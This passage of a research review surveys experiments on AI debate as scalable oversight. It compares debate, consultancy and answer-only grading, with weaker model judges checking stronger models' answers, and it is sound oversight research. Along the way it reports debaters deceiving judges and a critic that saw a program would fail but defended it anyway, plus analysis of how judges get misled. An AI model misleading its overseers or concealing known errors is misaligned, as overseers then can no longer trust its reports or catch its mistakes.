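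The figures for people with access to the full story are estimates. Khan and colleagues took theirs from QuALITY's own readers, who scored 89% on a somewhat harder selection of questions. Debate's gains over no help are still large, at 28 points for both model and human judges.

The human results come from 953 judgements by 21 people, whom the researchers selected for agreeing with one another and explaining their verdicts well, without using the correct answers. Debate beat consultancy whether the judges read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) or could question the models as they went (p = 0.048). Letting judges ask questions did not make debate more accurate, which surprised the researchers, because judges can use questions to steer the debate towards whatever they are unsure about. In debates with a finished transcript, judges were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and 94%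 of those verdicts were right.

Khan and colleagues also tested whether judges do better as debaters get better at winning. They built 20 debaters by combining four language models with different ways of improving a draft, and used a tournament to give each an Elo rating. Each debater then debated a copy of itself on new questions. Judges chose the right answer more often when the debaters had higher ratings. Debaters were more persuasive when defending the right answer, and this advantage grew with their rating. By contrast, judges were less accurate with consultants that won more often, because selecting the best of many drafts improved the case for wrong answers more than the case for right ones.

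This is the most encouraging result in the paper, since developers can reward winning without knowing the right answer. But the 20 debaters differed in more than persuasiveness: the choice of underlying model affected the ratings most, and stronger debaters also gave more genuine quotations and fewer invented ones. Perhaps the judges did better simply because more capable models find better evidence. These models had also been trained earlier to be honest, and nobody knows whether the trend would hold for a model that was good at deception and inclined to it. The human debaters offer some reassurance, since they often deceived judges when acting as consultants, yet debate still reached 84% accuracy.

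### Beyond science fiction

Kenton and colleagues checked whether the result held for other texts. Three of their nine tasks were extractive, meaning the debaters could quote from an article that the judge did not have. The first used QuALITY, and the second used BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles. The third used GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, with an expert's explanation of the right answer as the debaters' article. Two copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro debated for three rounds, each using the best of four drafts.

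Three of the four judges (GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro) did better with debate than when they answered alone without the article. The weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did no better with debate than alone. All four did best when they read the article and answered. Kenton and colleagues conclude that even a weak model uses information best when it reads it directly, without debaters filtering it.

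The three tasks are not equally strong evidence. A judge may already know the facts behind a BoolQ question, so the hidden article matters less. On the GPQA task, the debater with the wrong answer must argue against an explanation that its opponent can quote, which unusually favours the honest side. More persuasive debaters again made judges more accurate on the extractive tasks, but the improvement was smaller and less consistent than Khan and colleagues found.

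Debate's lead over consultancy also depended on assigning the answers at random. When the stronger model chose its own side on these tasks, judges were more accurate with open consultancy than with open debate, because the model usually chose correctly and an opponent could then only cast doubt on a right answer. But when the model chose wrongly, judges noticed much more often if there was an opponent. An overseer might reasonably accept lower overall accuracy for this, because the purpose of oversight is to catch the stronger model's errors.

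### Better judgement, or just more text?

If judges do best with the whole article, debate may only be an indirect way of giving them some of the text that the experimenters withheld, and may not improve their judgement.

Several findings suggest that quotations help judges more than arguments do. In the one-turn experiment by Parrish and colleagues, passages raised accuracy but arguments did not. With model judges, Khan and colleagues got their best results from quotations alone, but they kept the arguments because these make a debate easier for people to read and closer to how people would use language models. Of the 16 human judges who filled in a feedback form, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. Kenton and colleagues infer that verified quotation contributes more to accuracy on QuALITY than argument does, but they add that real overseers may have no tool for verifying quotations.

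Khan and colleagues' model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds of debate, and Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three. These results suggest that refutation is not the main reason debate helps judges, since the two sides of a simultaneous debate cannot answer each other until the second round. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) isolated refutation more directly, although with trained models. In its "double consultancy", the judge reads the cases for both answers side by side, but neither advocate sees the other's. This closed most of the accuracy gap between debate and ordinary consultancy, so most of debate's advantage in that experiment came from the judge seeing both cases rather than from the advocates answering each other.

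Still, the amount of text can't be the whole explanation. In the human experiment by Michael and colleagues, consultants revealed 5.8% of the story on average and debaters only 3.5%, yet judges were ten percentage points more accurate with debate. Which passages the judge sees also matters, and a debater defending the right answer has a reason to look for the decisive ones. Consistent with this, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations in 67% of the mistaken debate verdicts that Khan and colleagues examined.

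Refutation may also matter more than the experiments with model judges suggest. The honest debater failed to answer the other side properly in 26% of the same mistaken verdicts. In the earlier human debates, a quarter of the mistakes came from judges who stopped after a single round, before either side could reply. These counts are weaker evidence than a controlled comparison, though, because they don't show how often judges got the answer right under the same conditions.

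Debate probably helps here because two opponents search the text for the judge. That would be useful in practice, because someone supervising a model that has read thousands of scientific papers is in much the same position as a judge who hasn't read the story. But the complexity argument describes a different benefit, which is that refutation lets a judge settle a question whose full reasoning would be too much to check.

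### Is the setting too narrow?

Researchers disagree about what hiding a text from the judge tests. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), which uses QuALITY in the same way, argues that a judge without the story must decide purely on the quality of the arguments, so the outcome depends more on reasoning skill. The better results with quotations alone count against this. Kenton and colleagues, who share Jiang and colleagues' objection, call the judge only "artificially" limited, whereas people will probably trail future systems in mathematics, logic and creativity as well as in what they have read.

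When Khan and colleagues announced their findings online, a reader made a similar complaint about the abstract, which said that debate "consistently helps" models and people answer questions. The reader wanted it to say that the result came from one dataset, with debaters who knew more than otherwise similar judges. The reader thought the researchers had found a case where debate works, and considered this weaker evidence than choosing an interesting task in advance and finding that debate worked on it. The reader suggested that physics questions would be a more natural test, with a notably weaker model as the judge and that model's own answers as the baseline. Another reader wanted the title to say "led" instead of "leads".

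One of the researchers agreed that QuALITY was narrow and promised to add caveats to the abstract. An appendix to the paper reports that the team first tried tasks with no hidden text and moved to QuALITY after a few weeks without success. The researcher did not think those failures were strong evidence, because the team had not trained any models and models weaker than GPT-4 were too poor at judging. Hiding a text let the team use the strongest model available as the judge while still giving it something to learn from the debaters.

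Another limit, which Khan and colleagues acknowledge, is that their results depend on verified quotations. They expect useful forms of debate in other fields to need some equivalent, such as experimental data in physics or simulators in mathematics. The researcher who replied to the criticism also proposed a test of debate. Once a clearly stronger generation of models existed, GPT-4 could judge their debates with nothing hidden from it, on tasks where they far outperformed it. If GPT-4 did no better than when answering alone, the researcher would have less confidence in debate.

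## Does untrained debate win when the judge sees the whole question?

When nothing is hidden from the judge, untrained debate has shown little or no advantage over direct QA. The main evidence comes from six of the nine tasks studied by Kenton and colleagues, in which the judge saw everything the debaters saw. On these tasks, judges weaker than the debaters did about as well after a debate as they did alone, or slightly better.

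### Six tasks with nothing hidden

Five of the six tasks use only text, and Kenton and colleagues call them closed. MMLU has exam questions, and GPQA has science questions. TruthfulQA contains questions that tempt models to repeat common falsehoods. In GSM8KQA, the two options are short Python programs that Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote for a grade-school word problem, and only one outputs the right answer. In PrOntoQA, the options are two chains of reasoning from made-up premises, such as "Fae is a cat". The wrong chain is a copy of the right one with "is" and "is not" swapped. The sixth task, MMMU, has college-level questions about images. The study used 128 questions per task, for a total of 640 closed questions and 128 with images.

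Two copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro debated for three rounds, as on the extractive tasks, but they had no article to quote, so they could help the judge only by knowing more or reasoning better. PrOntoQA is close to the situation the theory describes, because the false step is on the page and the honest debater only has to point to it. TruthfulQA is further from it, because a dispute may depend on facts that nobody involved can look up. In one consultancy, the consultant claimed that a program had beaten a professional Go player in 1996. When the judge asked for the names of the program and the player, the consultant mentioned a 1990s program called Handtalk but no player. The judge could not check the claim, but rejected it because the consultant was evasive.

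Kenton and colleagues compared protocols with a paired permutation test. The test takes the judge's two scores on each question, one with debate and one alone, and randomly swaps them or leaves them as they are. It then recalculates the average difference across all questions. After 10,000 shuffles, the p-value is roughly the share that gave a difference at least as large as the real one.

| Judge | Ability compared with the debaters | Tasks | Debate compared with direct QA |
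|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Much weaker | Closed | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Weaker | Closed | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Weaker | Closed | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Same model | Closed | Worse |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Same model | Images | No significant difference (p = 0.11) |

Debate did beat consultancy, a weak baseline, on the closed tasks.

### Which judges are a fair test?

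Kenton and colleagues give little weight to two of the four judges. Gemini 1.5 Pro is the same model as the debaters, so it has no stronger model to learn from. They think Gemma 7B is probably too weak to benefit much from a debate. They rely on the other two, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which are roughly equal as judges, and conclude that debate has a small benefit or none.

It is reasonable to set Gemini 1.5 Pro aside, because scalable oversight is meant to supervise a system more capable than the judge. That also excludes the result on images, since Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only one of the four judges that could process them, so the study has no test of weak supervision on images. The loss on closed tasks is still informative, because a judge could ignore the debate and answer as it would alone. Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse with the debate than without it, so the transcripts must have misled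 or distracted it.

The case for discounting Gemma 7B is weaker. The explanation came after the result, and a judge far below the debaters may be the better model of people supervising a very capable AI. If debate harms judges below some level of ability, it matters a great deal whether people are above it. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a 2026 study of code and logic problems, does give the explanation some support. It found gains for judges above a capability threshold, but not for judges already as good as the critic at telling right answers from wrong ones.

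Even GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro may have been only slightly less able than the debaters on these tasks. On the closed tasks, the debater model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, itself chose the right answer 84% of the time. If a weaker judge scored 74% alone, a debate that closed half of the ten-point gap would raise the judge's score by only five points.

### How much can one p-value bear?

The evidence for a benefit on closed tasks comes down to GPT-3.5's p-value of 0.037. Kenton and colleagues treat anything below 0.05 as significant and mention no correction for making several comparisons. If debate made no difference to any of the four judges, and the four tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result in either direction would be

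$$1 - 0.95^4 \approx 19\%.$$

A common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests. The threshold becomes 0.0125 for four judges, or 0.025 for the two that the researchers consider most relevant. GPT-3.5's result doesn't meet either threshold. The judges answered the same questions, so the tests aren't independent, but the correction doesn't require independence.

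However, the study could have missed a real benefit. Suppose debate changed GPT-3.5's verdict on 128 of the 640 closed questions. If it corrected 76 mistakes and caused 52 new ones, the gain would be 24 questions, or 3.75 percentage points, and the p-value would be around 0.04. With that many changed verdicts, a test of this size would probably miss a true gain of two or three points. (The real test was probably somewhat more sensitive, because the researchers ran most questions twice with the answers in a different order.) So the p-value of 0.1 for Gemini 1.0 Pro doesn't show that debate didn't help it. The task with images had only 128 questions, so a difference would have to be about eight points to be significant.

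In an online discussion of the paper, a reader suggested that the judges might have seen the benchmark questions in training, which would leave little room for debate to improve their accuracy. One of the researchers replied that this could not be the main explanation, because none of the methods came close to 100% accuracy. They suspected that the wording of the prompts had a larger effect. Partial memorisation could still hide some of debate's benefit. If a judge had memorised 40% of the answers, a five-point gain on the remaining questions would appear as a three-point gain overall.

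Debate probably had a small effect on GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, but the study was too small to distinguish that from no effect. The results are evidence against a large benefit, such as the 28-point gain Khan and colleagues found when they hid the story from the judge.

### What went wrong in the debates?

Kenton and colleagues read 24 closed-task debates in which Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest judge, chose the wrong answer. Twelve came from PrOntoQA, and in 11 of these the judge made a logical error of its own. The honest debater had often correctly identified the flaw in its opponent's argument, as the theory of debate predicts, but the judge failed to recognise the refutation.

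The 12 mistakes on TruthfulQA were more varied. Six of the questions were ambiguous, and the dishonest debater won by choosing an interpretation that suited its answer. In two debates the honest debater argued badly, and in two more the judge overlooked part of the question. The judge made a logical error in one debate, and the dispute in another could not be settled without outside information.

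This pattern differs from the one in the hidden-evidence debates that Khan and colleagues examined, where the most common problem was that the honest debater chose poor quotations. On PrOntoQA, better debaters would probably not have helped much, since the judge already had the decisive argument. The sample of mistakes is small and the judge is no weaker than the debaters, but the pattern fits Kenton and colleagues' suspicion that judges need some training on debates.

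### More rounds, better drafts and the last word

Kenton and colleagues also varied the debate format. Cutting debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference to the judges' accuracy, and using a single draft of each argument instead of the best of four did not substantially reduce it. They call both findings "mildly negative" for debate as a training method.

The result on rounds is a bad sign for debate because a one-round simultaneous debate contains no rebuttals. On the extractive tasks, judges might do well after one round because they have already seen the decisive quotation. That wouldn't explain the result on the closed tasks, where refutation ought to matter most. Kenton and colleagues add that the result might change if training taught debaters to use the later rounds to attack their opponent's claims.

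Choosing the most persuasive draft is an easy substitute for training a debater to win. The chosen drafts made Gemini 1.5 Pro more persuasive, as measured by its Elo rating, but did not make the judges significantly more accurate. If training had the same effect, debaters would get better at winning without making the verdicts more accurate.

Choosing the best of $N$ drafts is a weak substitute for training, however. Even if the selecting model ranked drafts perfectly, the best one would fall on average at the $N/(N+1)$ quantile of the arguments the debater already writes, which is the 80th percentile for four drafts. Training could produce arguments that the original model would almost never write. Gemini 1.5 Pro also chose the drafts for every judge, although a weaker judge may find different arguments persuasive. Khan and colleagues found that accuracy rose less with the number of drafts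 when a model other than the judge chose them, so using Gemini 1.5 Pro to choose for other judges may have hidden some benefit.

Turn order made no significant difference either. In a sequential debate, Bob replies after reading Alice's latest argument and therefore has the last word. Kenton and colleagues conclude that this asymmetry is unimportant, but average accuracy is a poor way to detect it. Because they randomised the order, Bob defended the right answer about half the time. If the last word made judges five points more likely to side with Bob, accuracy would rise by five points when he was right and fall by five when he was wrong, so the average would not change. The finding shows that experimenters can use either format without affecting average accuracy, not that the last word gives no advantage. (Showing the judge worked examples, or having it reason before answering, brought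 no consistent improvement.)

More capable debaters made less difference on the closed tasks than on the extractive ones. Kenton and colleagues held one-round debates between five debaters, ranging from Gemma 7B to a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that used the best of four drafts, and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged them. On the closed tasks, the debaters' Elo ratings were closer together and the judge's accuracy varied less. The researchers suggest that the judge depends less on the debaters when it can see everything they see.

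All five debaters were more persuasive when they defended the right answer, and this advantage was often largest on closed tasks. This supports the claim by Irving and colleagues that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the advantage did not clearly grow as debaters became more persuasive, whereas it did in the experiment by Khan and colleagues on QuALITY.

The models' earlier training in honesty may explain part of debate's advantage. Models assigned to defend a wrong answer often concede, and on datasets such as MMLU, Khan and colleagues could not stop this by changing the prompts. A judge can easily decide a debate in which one side gives up, so debate may look better on closed tasks than it would against a model that kept lying.

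### When the stronger model chooses its answer

In the results so far, the experimenters assigned the answers, but Kenton and colleagues also had the stronger model defend the answer it would have given itself. Gemini 1.5 Pro chose correctly on 84% of the closed questions and 71% of those with images. In open consultancy, judges were about equally likely to accept its choice whether it was right or wrong. In open debate, they rejected its wrong choices far more often, but they also rejected somewhat more of its right ones.

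These effects can cancel out in the overall accuracy. The following numbers are invented, but they show the pattern for 100 closed questions on which the model chooses correctly 84 times:

| Protocol | Right choices accepted | Wrong choices accepted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open consultancy | 75 of 84 | 14 of 16 | 77 of 100 |
| Open debate | 71 of 84 | 10 of 16 | 77 of 100 |

Both judges are right 77 times, but they would affect a model in training differently. The consultancy judge rewards 89% of right choices and 88% of wrong ones, so the model has almost no incentive to be right. The debate judge rewards 85% of right choices and 63% of wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues therefore argue that training with open consultancy risks amplifying the stronger model's mistakes, and that open debate is less likely to do so.

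When the model is right 84% of the time, a judge has to catch about five percentage points more of its wrong choices to make up for each 1% of its right choices that the judge wrongly rejects. On the closed tasks and images, the strongest judge was about equally accurate with open debate and open consultancy, while weaker judges were less accurate with open debate. As the stronger model improves, its errors become rarer and overall accuracy becomes a poorer measure of whether the judge can catch them.

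Judges were worse at rejecting a wrong answer when the consultant had chosen it than when the experimenters had assigned it. Kenton and colleagues suggest this is because the questions a strong model gets wrong are harder than average. Experiments with assigned answers may therefore overestimate how well a judge would catch a capable model's genuine mistakes.

The open-role results are the most encouraging part of the study for debate, but they don't show that debate beats direct QA. The researchers ran no new debates and only noted which side the model would have chosen, so open debate has the same overall accuracy as the ordinary debates, which were no more accurate than direct QA for most judges. Even without a debate, a judge would disagree with some of the stronger model's wrong answers. To show that debate helps the judge catch errors, the researchers would have to compare the judge's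 decisions after debate with its own answers to the same questions, or with answer-only grading.

The rule that the opponent must always disagree may account for some of the right answers lost. Kenton and colleagues suggest letting both debaters choose freely, and *When does debate help a weak judge?* followed this suggestion by letting the critic decide whether to agree.

### Earlier failures and a proposed test

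Before settling on QuALITY, Khan and colleagues tried debate without hidden text. With GPT-4 as both debaters and judge, debate scored below the best single-model method on nine of ten benchmarks, with TruthfulQA as the exception. The comparison was demanding because debate was measured against the best of four ways of prompting a single model: asking the question directly, showing it five worked examples, having it reason step by step, or having it make a plan first.

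Using one model for every role makes it hard for debate to help. GPT-4 scored above 70% on these benchmarks without debate, so the judge had little to learn, and one of the researchers later suggested that transcripts mostly added noise to decisions that were already good. The team then tried GPQA, where GPT-4 scored below 40% even with worked examples and step-by-step reasoning. Because the debaters were the same model, they didn't know enough to build a persuasive case.

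Khan and colleagues also tested debaters stronger than the judge, which should avoid this problem, although Kenton and colleagues describe that study as reporting only judges as strong as the debaters. Claude 2 judged debates between GPT-4 models and did no better on tasks such as MMLU than when it answered directly. Khan and colleagues suspected that Claude 2 was not good enough at weighing arguments, and they recommended repeating the experiment with the next generation of models, especially on hard subjects such as those in GPQA.

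One of the researchers later proposed having GPT-4 judge debates between much stronger models, which would know enough to argue well and leave the judge plenty of room to improve. If debate still failed to help, it would be harder to blame a small gap in ability or a judge of Claude 2's level, so the failure would be stronger evidence against untrained debate than any of the 2024 results. It would not show whether a judge trained on debates could do better. Pairs of models with gaps that large now exist, and Elasky and colleagues have tested some of them with a critic in place of the second debater.

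## When does a critic's argument help the judge?

A critic helps most when it can tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge can alone. Elasky and colleagues reached this conclusion in May 2026 after testing debate on five pairs of models, with nothing hidden from the judge. Debate improved the verdicts for three pairs and made no measurable difference for the other two. They also argue, with weaker evidence, that the judge has to check the critic's claims instead of repeating them.

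### How the experiment worked

In each pair, the stronger model first wrote a solution. A second copy of that model, the critic, read it and decided whether to agree. The two copies then wrote two rounds of speeches, and the weaker model, as judge, marked the solution right or wrong. Neither debater could change position during the debate. Both won if the solution was right and the critic agreed, and both lost if it was wrong and the critic missed the error.

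The problems were 976 competitive programming tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. A program was correct if it passed hidden tests, which the judge could not run. In an ARC puzzle, a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a rule, and the solver must apply the rule to a new grid and get every cell right.

The main baseline was open consultancy, in which the proposer defended its own solution for two rounds without a critic. Elasky and colleagues also tested answer-only grading and a shortened debate, in which the judge saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement. The last four columns of the table below give the judge's macro-F1.

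| Debater, judge | Task | Solved alone (debater, judge) | Answer-only grading | Open consultancy | Critic's opening only | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5%, 12.5% | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5%, 28.8% | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7%, 65.2% | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
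| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7%, 59.0% | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2%, 52.0% | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points (hundredths of macro-F1) for the first three pairs. For the large Qwen pair, about half of that lead came from instructions in the judge's prompt to distrust the proposer and look for a failing input. Without those instructions, the judge's score rose by about eight points in consultancy and by only one in debate. That left a lead of 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues consider the more reliable estimate. They did not repeat the puzzles with the simpler prompt. For the last two pairs, debate's lead was 1.4 and −0.2 points, and the samples were large enough to make a gain of more than three to five points unlikely.

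In the discussion under *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments worried that macro-F1 favours whichever protocol makes the judge split its verdicts more evenly. Elasky and colleagues replied that, for the large Qwen pair, random guessing at the same approval rates would give debate a lead of about one point, compared with the measured lead of 14. Debate also beat consultancy on plain accuracy, by 7.6 to 10.9 points across the three pairs.

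### Debate against answer-only grading

Debate also beat answer-only grading, the fairer comparison, by 15 to 19 points for the first three pairs, but gained one point or less for the other two. With the simpler prompt, the gain for the large Qwen pair was about 10 points.

The direct QA figures in the third column show only how hard the problems were, because producing a grid is a different task from judging whether one is correct. Gemini 3 Flash was right 75.8% of the time with answer-only grading and 91.7% of the time after a debate. A judge that approved everything would have been right about 62% of the time.

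The figures below show how the judge's errors changed. The first in each pair is the percentage of all verdicts in which the judge accepted a wrong solution, and the second is the percentage in which it rejected a right one.

| Debater, judge | Answer-only grading | Open consultancy | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 13.3, 10.8 | 18.3, 0.8 | 8.3, 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 16.0, 21.0 | 27.7, 2.5 | 18.5, 0.8 |
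| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 17.0, 4.7 | 16.0, 3.5 | 8.7, 3.4 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 13.0, 3.7 | 13.5, 4.6 | 13.5, 3.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 11.3, 13.8 | 13.3, 10.3 | 14.9, 7.5 |

Elasky and colleagues emphasise that false acceptances fell by 7.3 to 10 points for the first three pairs. They consider these the worse error, because approving a wrong solution during training rewards flawed work, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. But that fall is relative to consultancy, which had raised false acceptances on the puzzles. Compared with answer-only grading, debate made Opus 4.5 accept slightly more wrong solutions (18.5% of verdicts instead of 16.0%), so its whole improvement came from no longer rejecting right ones.

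Even where debate helped, the judges missed many errors. After a debate, Gemini 3 Flash accepted about 22% of the wrong solutions, Qwen3.5-35B about 33% and Opus 4.5 about 47%. On the puzzles, the judges made nearly all of these mistakes by adopting the proposer's rule and testing the grid against it. Critics usually missed errors for the same reason.

### A critic that is better than the judge

The critic was a copy of the proposer, but it could still add something because models are often better at marking solutions than at producing them. The debaters solved 60–74% of the problems and marked 76–91% of solutions correctly. All five pairs had this advantage, so it can't explain why debate helped only three of them.

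Elasky and colleagues found that the critic's lead over the judge separated the cases where the critic's argument helped from those where it didn't. They scored both by macro-F1, the critic on its decisions to agree or disagree and the judge on its verdicts under answer-only grading. The critic's scores below are calculated from the published counts of its right and wrong decisions.

| Debater, judge | Judge, answer-only | Critic's own decision | Judge after debate |
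|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

In the first three pairs, the critic scored 12 to 20 points higher than the judge, and debate raised the judge's score to about the critic's. In the last two, the critic had nothing useful to tell the judge.

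The best evidence for this explanation comes from an experiment that changed only the judge and found that debate helped the better judge much less. Elasky and colleagues gave the large Qwen pair's transcripts to Qwen3.5-122B, the model that had written them. Its answer-only score was 0.801, compared with 0.661 for the smaller judge, but the two judges scored almost the same after debate. Debate's lead over consultancy was 14.0 points with the smaller judge and 3.3 with the larger one.

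### Verification and testimony

Elasky and colleagues' other condition is about how the judge uses the critic's argument. The judge can treat it as a claim to verify, for instance by tracing the program on the input that the critic says will fail, or as testimony, summarising what each side said before choosing a side.

Claude Opus read samples of correct verdicts and recorded whether the judge had done its own work. In the three pairs that gained, the judges had done so in 91–100% of correct verdicts after a full debate. The gpt-oss judge did its own work in 82% of correct verdicts after consultancy but only 31% after a debate, and Qwen3-4B's rate fell from 67% to 53%. Nobody checked Claude's labels against a person's, and one of the judges it rated was from its own model family. The fall for gpt-oss is probably too large to be explained by labelling errors.

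In one puzzle, the judge, Opus 4.5, checked the critic's objection for itself. The solver, Opus 4.6, had to extend a 10-by-10 pattern into a 20-by-20 grid and got 165 of the 400 cells wrong. In consultancy, Opus 4.5 checked the rows that the consultant had pointed to and accepted the grid. In the debate, the critic noticed that the bottom-right quarter was an exact copy of the original pattern, unlike in a similar example, but then dropped the objection and agreed with the solution. Opus 4.5 returned to the objection, compared the grid with all five examples, concluded that the pattern should appear only once, and rejected the solution.

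A programming task shows the opposite behaviour. The task was to find how many grid points must be blocked to separate every point within distance $n$ of the origin from the points further out. The answers for $n=1$, 2 and 3 are 4, 8 and 16. The program by gpt-oss-120B rounded $n$ up to a power of two and multiplied by four, which fits those three cases. The critic rightly disagreed, but it attacked a program that printed $4n$ instead of the one submitted, and accepted the proposer's formula as correct. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, checked the program against a table of expected answers, but those beyond the given examples came from the proposer's formula. It approved the program with 99% confidence. The judge's expected answer for $n=10$ was 64, but the right answer is $4\lfloor 10\sqrt2\rfloor = 56$.

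In their account of this second case, Elasky and colleagues say that the program lacked a special case for $n=0$ and that the judge invented one, but the program in their published transcript contains it. Their account of their main example of a successful debate about code also conflicts with the transcript. They credit the critic with an objection that exposed a faulty program, but in the transcript the critic agreed with the program. It had worked out in its reasoning that the program would fail on a certain input, but defended it anyway because it took its instructions to forbid changing sides. The judge found a failing input itself.

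These transcripts show that some judges check solutions carefully and others don't. The transcripts are poor evidence that a judge must verify the critic's objection before debate can help, because in both successful cases the critic ended up endorsing a wrong solution.

### Are the judges only deferring to the critic?

The judges in the first three pairs scored about as well as their critics, so using the critic's decision as the verdict would have worked about as well. Similar scores don't prove that the judge copied the critic, because the two could have made different mistakes. But in the June 2026 version of *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky and colleagues write that the judge is "likely just rubber stamping". The large Qwen pair's judge had a recall of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop is due to difficulty, since the critic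 tends to be wrong on harder problems.

This judge showed its own work in 98% of the correct debate verdicts that Claude reviewed. A judge can evidently write out a check and still reach whatever conclusion the critic suggested. The gpt-oss judge rarely showed checking after a debate but scored six points above its critic, so it can't simply have copied the critic's decisions. The verification rates are therefore a poor measure of how independent a judge is.

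For oversight, the judge's independence matters more than its average score. If the critic is reliable, a developer can use its verdicts directly. The judge is needed when the critic is wrong or dishonest, and this experiment hardly tests those cases because the critic had no incentive to mislead. The researcher who questioned macro-F1 made a similar point, calling the method "a scaffolded grader" rather than adversarial debate. Elasky and colleagues agreed that it isn't adversarial and said they want to train models in both kinds of debate.

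### One critique is enough

The critic's opening statement provided nearly all the benefit. For the three pairs that benefited, the judge gave the same verdict with and without the later speeches in 94–99% of cases, and the scores did not differ significantly. For the smallest pair, the later speeches changed 104 rejections to approvals and 28 approvals to rejections but did not improve the score.

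This doesn't show that refutation is useless, because the critic had already read the solution and could refute it in its opening. More rounds help in disputes like the prime-counting game, but when a program is faulty, the critic can often name a failing input straight away.

Stopping after the critique makes debate much cheaper. Elasky and colleagues estimate that marking one puzzle solution with the Gemini pair cost about 6 cents with answer-only grading, 13 cents with the critic's opening and 49 cents with a full debate. For the Opus pair, the figures were 43 cents, 76 cents and $1.55. These exclude the cost of writing the solution. In all three pairs that gained, the single critique was also cheaper than consultancy, and the judge's verdicts were better.

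Extra computation alone probably doesn't explain the gain. Elasky and colleagues tested this on two Qwen pairs by adding a second consultant, which wrote and defended a separate solution. The addition made no significant difference for the larger pair and lowered the smaller judge's score by 5.6 points. They did not test using the extra computation on the judge, for instance by taking the majority of several verdicts. Their results also come from debate between existing models, and later speeches might help more in training.

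### How far does the explanation reach?

Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Ranking them by an irrelevant property would put the three that gained on top by luck one time in ten. Elasky and colleagues considered at least three properties: the judge's raw ability, the debater's advantage at marking over solving, and the critic's lead over the judge. If these were independent, the chance that at least one would fit by luck would be $1-0.9^3$, or about 27%. The experiment that changed only the judge makes it less likely that the critic's lead fits by luck.

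No such experiment supports the condition about checking. The two pairs without a better critic were also the two whose judges stopped checking, so no pair shows what happens when a better critic is paired with a judge that has stopped checking. In all five pairs, the critic and judge came from the same family of models. Readers pointed out that such a judge might understand the critic unusually well, or share its blind spots.

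The June version added mathematics problems for three of the pairs. Debate now beat consultancy in five of the eight combinations of pair and subject, but one of those gains disappears when debate is compared with answer-only grading. The gpt-oss judge scored 0.682 with consultancy, 0.746 with debate and 0.750 when it saw only the solution, so debate only avoided the harm that consultancy did to its verdicts. With debate, the large Qwen pair still scored about five points higher than with answer-only grading, while the smallest pair scored five points lower.

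In an earlier study by the same group, from February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako tested weaker models, including GPT-5-mini as debater with GPT-5-nano as judge, and got mostly negative results. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, and showing the judge only the solutions worked at least as well as either method. In one format, two proposers defended rival programs, and the judge accepted 90% of wrong programs after a debate, compared with 30% when it saw only the programs. Elasky and Nakasako attributed the poor results to credulous judges, which seemed to decide as if one of two confident debaters had to be right. The May paper instead attributes them to faulty tests and ambiguous instructions in the benchmark, which let a critic make valid complaints about reasonable programs.

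The explanation would also fit several results from 2024. The debaters had a clear advantage over the judge when Khan and colleagues hid the story from the judge, but not when GPT-4 filled every role. Kenton and colleagues found little or no gain when nothing was hidden, which could be because the debaters had only a small advantage or because the judges failed to recognise correct refutations.

Elasky and colleagues don't claim to explain those results. They say their test does not apply cleanly to debates in which the experimenters assign each side an answer, as in the main experiments of both 2024 studies. A debater told to defend an answer doesn't decide whether it is right, so there is no decision to compare with the judge's own verdict.

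*When does debate help a weak judge?* does not claim that its findings extend to tasks without checkable answers, such as evaluating a research plan. Even on code, critics wrongly objected to a correct program in 3.0–10.7% of cases, compared with 0.8–1.7% for the puzzles, apparently because a false account of what a program does can sound plausible to a judge who can't run it. The paper therefore recommends a trial on a small set of answers already known to be right or wrong, to see whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. Developers would have to repeat the trial if they then trained the critic, as Kenton and colleagues did in their 2026 work on reward hacking.

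## Do people gain more from debate than model judges do?

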